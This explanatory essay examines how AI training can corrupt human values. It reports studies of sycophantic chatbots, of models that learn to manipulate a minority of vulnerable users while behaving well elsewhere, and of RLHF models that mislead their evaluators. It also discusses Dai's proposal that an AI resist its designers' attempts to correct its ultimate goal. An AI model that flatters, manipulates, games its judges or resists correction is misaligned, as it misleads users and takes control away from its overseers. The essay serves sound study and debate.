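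A reader asked why a very intelligent AI that shared its user's values wouldn't foresee the danger and avoid it. Dai replied that foreseeing it might not be enough. The AI may face choices that it can't settle from what it knows about the user's values, and it may not know how to ask her without influencing her. For example, it has to describe an unfamiliar option to ask about it, and the description may determine her answer. If the AI is very cautious, it may do nothing or choose options that seem safe but achieve much less good than it could. If it is less cautious, it may corrupt her values while trying hard not to.

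### From a thumbs-up to a changed user

Here is how an ordinary chatbot might change a user's values without anyone intending it:

1. A woman has quarrelled with her brother about who should look after their mother, and she asks a chatbot for advice. Some of its replies take her side, while others ask how her brother sees it.
2. She gives a thumbs-up to 55% of the replies that take her side and 50% of the others. Other users rate advice about their own quarrels in much the same way.
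3. The company trains the chatbot to earn as many thumbs-up as possible. Taking the user's side earns slightly more, so the chatbot now does it nearly every time.
4. For months she hears that her brother is selfish and that she owes her family less than she thought. She stops phoning him and gradually comes to agree.
5. She now gives a thumbs-down to any reply that defends her brother, and the company uses her ratings to train the next version.

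The users' slight preference for flattery has produced a chatbot that almost always flatters them. The company would measure this as steady improvement, because its users' approval keeps rising.

Something like the training part of this story happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

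In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, and in one of them participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

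This is closer to Dai's worry than most persuasion experiments are, because whether you have treated someone badly is a moral question. Some participants may have been in the right, but Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been about equally at fault. They can't both have been right about how often they were to blame. The experiments didn't show that anyone's values had changed permanently, so the last part of the woman's story is still a guess.

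A chatbot trained on approval may treat different users differently, so a company that checks only its average behaviour may fail to protect some of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users would reward manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. At that rate, a company that checked 100 random conversations would expect only two to involve such users.

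### Do paid evaluators do better?

Companies also train chatbots on the judgements of paid evaluators, who have less reason than users to enjoy flattery. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's answers. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these ratings, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The search for high-scoring answers therefore uses a substitute for people, as the attacks on pictures and games described earlier did.

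In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training with human feedback teaches models to fool their judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. For each story question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who had the story in front of them, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

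After the training, evaluators approved of the models' work more often, but the work was hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues trained the story model with two different reward models. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. After training with the first, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, right and wrong, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. For computer programs, the share of wrong ones that evaluators accepted rose by about 18 percentage points.

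But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training had serious faults. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it couldn't tell which answers were true and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which didn't contain enough information to answer the question in 86% to 89% of cases. It could do little except guess and argue persuasively.

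Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model that could read whole stories, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Its accuracy rose to more than 70%, and it showed no sign of learning to fool the reward model. They didn't test the new model on people or repeat the programming experiment, although they found that the programming model had sometimes received incomplete instructions too. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and point out that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings.

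So the 2024 experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training makes models deceptive. It is better evidence about people, because the evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound convincing. But they were working under difficult conditions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or just under 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators who had read the whole story might have caught many of the errors.

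The reward model could do better once it had the story. Some apparent weaknesses in human judgement are due to a lack of information, which a company can often fix. More information would help less with moral questions on which people disagree even when they know all the facts.

### Corruption on purpose

Dai's second problem arises in a world where many AI systems serve different owners. An owner could gain by using his system to change other people's values in his favour, even if they lost more than he gained. A reader asked why this was more worrying than other conflicts between powerful AI systems, such as an arms race, and thought it more important to avoid such a world altogether. Dai answered that AI systems might learn to cooperate, perhaps by merging. But the terms of a merger would probably depend on each side's strength beforehand, which would favour people whose certainty about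 their values already makes those values easier to protect.

Li and Yin showed in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that an attacker can already do something similar on a small scale. An AI helped participants make decisions, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. It gave them a recommendation and an explanation of how much each fact about the case had supposedly contributed to that recommendation.

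The researchers recorded the decisions of 42 to 80 people on each of four tasks and trained a small network to predict them. They then used the network to find explanations that would push people towards a chosen answer. For example, they tried to make participants predict that black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants wouldn't. They left the AI's recommendations unchanged, and every altered explanation still had to support its recommendation.

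The altered explanations made decisions about defendants and people's incomes significantly less fair by one standard measure, and decisions about political bias in texts less fair by another. On the fourth task, spotting toxic comments, the effect could have been due to chance. Participants rated the altered explanations as no less clear or useful than the genuine ones. When Li and Yin used the same method to push people towards the answer that was probably right, accuracy improved on three of the four tasks, and again people didn't notice. People therefore can't easily tell whether such an explanation is meant to help or mislead them.

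An attacker may not need a model of how people decide. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model write explanations for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7.

| Why people said they trusted or distrusted the answer | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
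|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People gave the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. The most effective explanations sounded like an expert's, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional language generally worked less well, so someone on guard against flattery could still have trusted the wrong answers.

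The people who relied on explanations presumably didn't know the answer, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. They would have been more sensible to distrust both. Fan and colleagues also measured people's reported trust, not what they would have done with the answers. But hardly anyone has relevant knowledge to fall back on when judging a moral question in an unfamiliar situation, so most people would be like those who relied on the explanations.

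### Training the overseers

Shah hoped to deal with human weaknesses by training overseers, the people whose judgements train, correct or approve an AI system. Overseers could learn to be more cautious, take more time over decisions and admit when they were unsure about a moral question, and the AI would learn these habits from them. If a user asked for a dangerous technology, the AI would then consider whether people were ready for it before providing it.

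Christiano replied that people have two roles in his plan for building AI, and that training overseers helps with only one of them. Some people teach the system how to reason and be helpful. Others are the people the finished system serves. He compared the first group to engineers at Google and the second to people who visit Google's website.

A company can select and train its engineers, but Christiano doubted that training would remove most of their weaknesses, so the company must also use their judgement in ways that tolerate errors. For example, it might ask them only about cases they understand well and compare several people's answers. But it can't replace its users with trained experts, because the finished system is supposed to help users, such as the woman who quarrelled with her brother, get what they themselves want.

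Christiano suggested protecting users by studying what corrupts people's values and by building AI that is better at helping people work out what they want. He also thought the designers of potentially manipulative technologies could make a big difference through their choice of default settings. For instance, a company could stop training on thumbs-up ratings of advice about personal quarrels unless the user opted in. Measures like these don't require anyone to know the moral truth, but a company that adopts them may lose approval and therefore customers.

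Dai objected to Shah's plan mainly because it would give a small group a great deal of power. If the overseers decided which technologies everyone else was ready for, they would also have to stop other people from building AI systems without such restrictions. That much power might corrupt them, and Dai doubted that any training could reliably prevent this. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure that it ruled out the plan.

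### Deferring to idealised humans

Dai himself proposed basing the AI's goals on the judgement of idealised humans instead of real ones. He imagined copying people's brains into a computer and letting them live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual world. Nobody outside could manipulate them, and they wouldn't have to face strange situations before they were ready. The AI's ultimate goal would be whatever they concluded it should be after careful reflection.

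Running such a world would take far too much computing power, so Dai's hybrid approach adds a second part. The designers would tell the AI that it could serve its ultimate goal by learning from real people for the time being. If those people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out directly what the idealised humans would want.

Shah first objected that he would often trust people in a situation more than people thinking about it from a safe distance. He mentioned the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. Christiano and Dai answered that idealised humans could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement, but nobody would force it on them before they were ready. Shah then withdrew the objection.

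The AI would also have to predict what the idealised humans would say, and its prediction could be wrong. Slepnev pointed out that idealised humans might realise they were probably in a simulation and behave differently. They might also look after themselves instead of the real people they were supposed to advise. And designers would need to make value judgements to decide what counts as a safe and supportive environment, as the example of the convert and her sceptical brother showed.

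The most serious objection is that Dai's AI would have to protect itself from real people. Dai said that it should resist attempts to change its ultimate goal, and should take precautions before it saw any sign of corruption. If the designers had described the idealised humans badly and tried to correct the mistake, the AI would resist that too.

### Whom should an AI obey?

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and more loosely if it helps them stay in control. Most regard this as a safety feature, because designers make mistakes and need to be able to fix them. Dai argued that corrigibility can also conflict with safety, because if someone has corrupted the people in charge, a corrigible AI will carry out their corrupted wishes, while a less obedient one might refuse.

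Christiano answered that an AI can be corrigible to anyone, so Dai's argument shows only that real people in ordinary conditions may not be the best choice. An AI could instead take corrections from idealised humans, or from real people in some protected environment. When Dai asked whether Christiano's method could produce an AI corrigible to idealised humans, Christiano said yes.

Dai still saw some tension, since even idealised humans could make mistakes. Another problem with Christiano's answer is that idealised humans exist only in the AI's calculations, so they can correct the AI only through its own predictions of what they would say. If those predictions are wrong, nobody outside the AI can fix them, whereas a real engineer who notices that something has gone wrong can press a switch. Giving the switch to people in a protected environment would avoid this difficulty, but someone would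 have to control the environment.

Companies already compromise between these options. Christiano and Dai agreed that a commercial AI would serve its users only within limits set by the company. For example, Dai said it wouldn't reveal its source code or explain how to break into a bank. These limits protect other people from a corrupted user but don't protect anyone from a corrupted company.

### Settling for a good enough plan

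Another response is to leave the judges as they are and search less hard for things they will like. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagined using an AI to search through possible futures for the one that looks best to us. The search would probably pick what he called a marketing world, which looks extremely attractive but may not be good to live in. It could also pick a siren world, which somebody has designed to look wonderful but be terrible.

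Armstrong suggested accepting a future that is good enough instead of looking for the one with the highest rating. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a fake that looks better than any good plan, and the other bad plans are easy to reject. The table shows how often we would choose a fake.

| Method | If 1 plan in 100 is good | If 1 plan in 1,000,000 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first plan that looks acceptable | 1% | 99% |
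| Take the top-rated of 100,000 plans | 99.995% | 99.995% |

Settling for the first acceptable plan works very well if good plans are common, but it hardly helps if they are much rarer than plans that only look good. We have reason to think many decent plans exist for familiar problems, such as planning a hospital. It is much harder to say how common good plans are for a society that includes copied minds.

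Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objects to designing an AI that searches for plans a judge will rate highly. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), he compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. If the second child becomes clever enough, he will look for ways to fool her, and she can avoid being fooled only if her judgement has no weak points. The first child has no reason to look for weak points, so her judgement doesn't need to be perfect.

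Turner concludes that designers should aim for AI that cares about good outcomes directly, rather than try to build a judge that nothing can fool. He thinks such an AI would avoid searching for plans that exploit errors in its own judgement, because it would realise those plans wouldn't achieve what it cares about. Similarly, someone who values her health doesn't want to find the most persuasive possible argument for smoking.

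Producing the first child is difficult because a mother can only praise what looks to her like hard work, and that praise could produce either child. An AI company faces the same problem, since it trains its systems on human approval and can't easily check what they have come to care about. If the approval contains systematic errors, such as a preference for flattery, the AI may come to value flattery for its own sake. Turner's argument gives a good reason not to make approval the AI's goal, but bad judgements during training can still affect what the AI learns to value.

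### Teaching a system to extend values

An AI will sometimes face situations that none of its trainers considered. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), part of a series of posts, proposes a research programme to teach AI systems to extend human values to such cases. Armstrong divides the task into three parts. The system must notice that a situation is new in a way that matters to someone's values, work out which values and concepts apply, and reach a good decision. The first part would be useful on its own, because the system could then stop and ask for help.

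Armstrong thinks extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts. Scientists could abandon the idea of a life force when it stopped being useful, but an AI that aims to prevent suffering can't abandon the idea of suffering just because it has found a simpler way to predict the world. It has to work out what counts as suffering in creatures unlike any it has met, and experiments can't settle that question the way they can settle whether a prediction is right.

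Armstrong also argues that the description of a case can determine how it is judged. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken to refute him. Armstrong gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude a similar scene but called the chicken a "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude recognised the likeness to the story but still concluded that the fellow was human. The example shows that a system that receives only a description depends heavily on whoever wrote it. It isn't strong evidence of a special weakness in AI, since most people would probably have assumed the same from that description, and Armstrong himself calls the wording misleading.

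Armstrong admits that his programme would probably also make AI systems more capable, and therefore more dangerous if the programme failed. He wants to start while systems are weaker and easier to correct, and leans towards founding a company because that would make it easier to keep dangerous results secret. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the method worked.

A reader asked how anyone could verify that such an AI was meeting its moral goals. Armstrong replied that researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that it extended human values at least as well as any human would. Such an AI would be much better than one that applied old rules blindly. But if Dai is right about people, an AI could meet this standard and still be badly wrong about copied minds.

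Dai considered a more ambitious alternative: work out what people are doing when they do philosophy well, and teach an AI to do it. The AI could then investigate what is good rather than just copy anyone's verdicts. Shah thought this would be very hard, since people have argued about what is good for thousands of years without reaching much agreement. Dai answered that few people had studied how philosophy works, so the problem might be easier than it looked. He was pessimistic mainly because he expected somebody to build an unsafe AI before anyone solved the problem.
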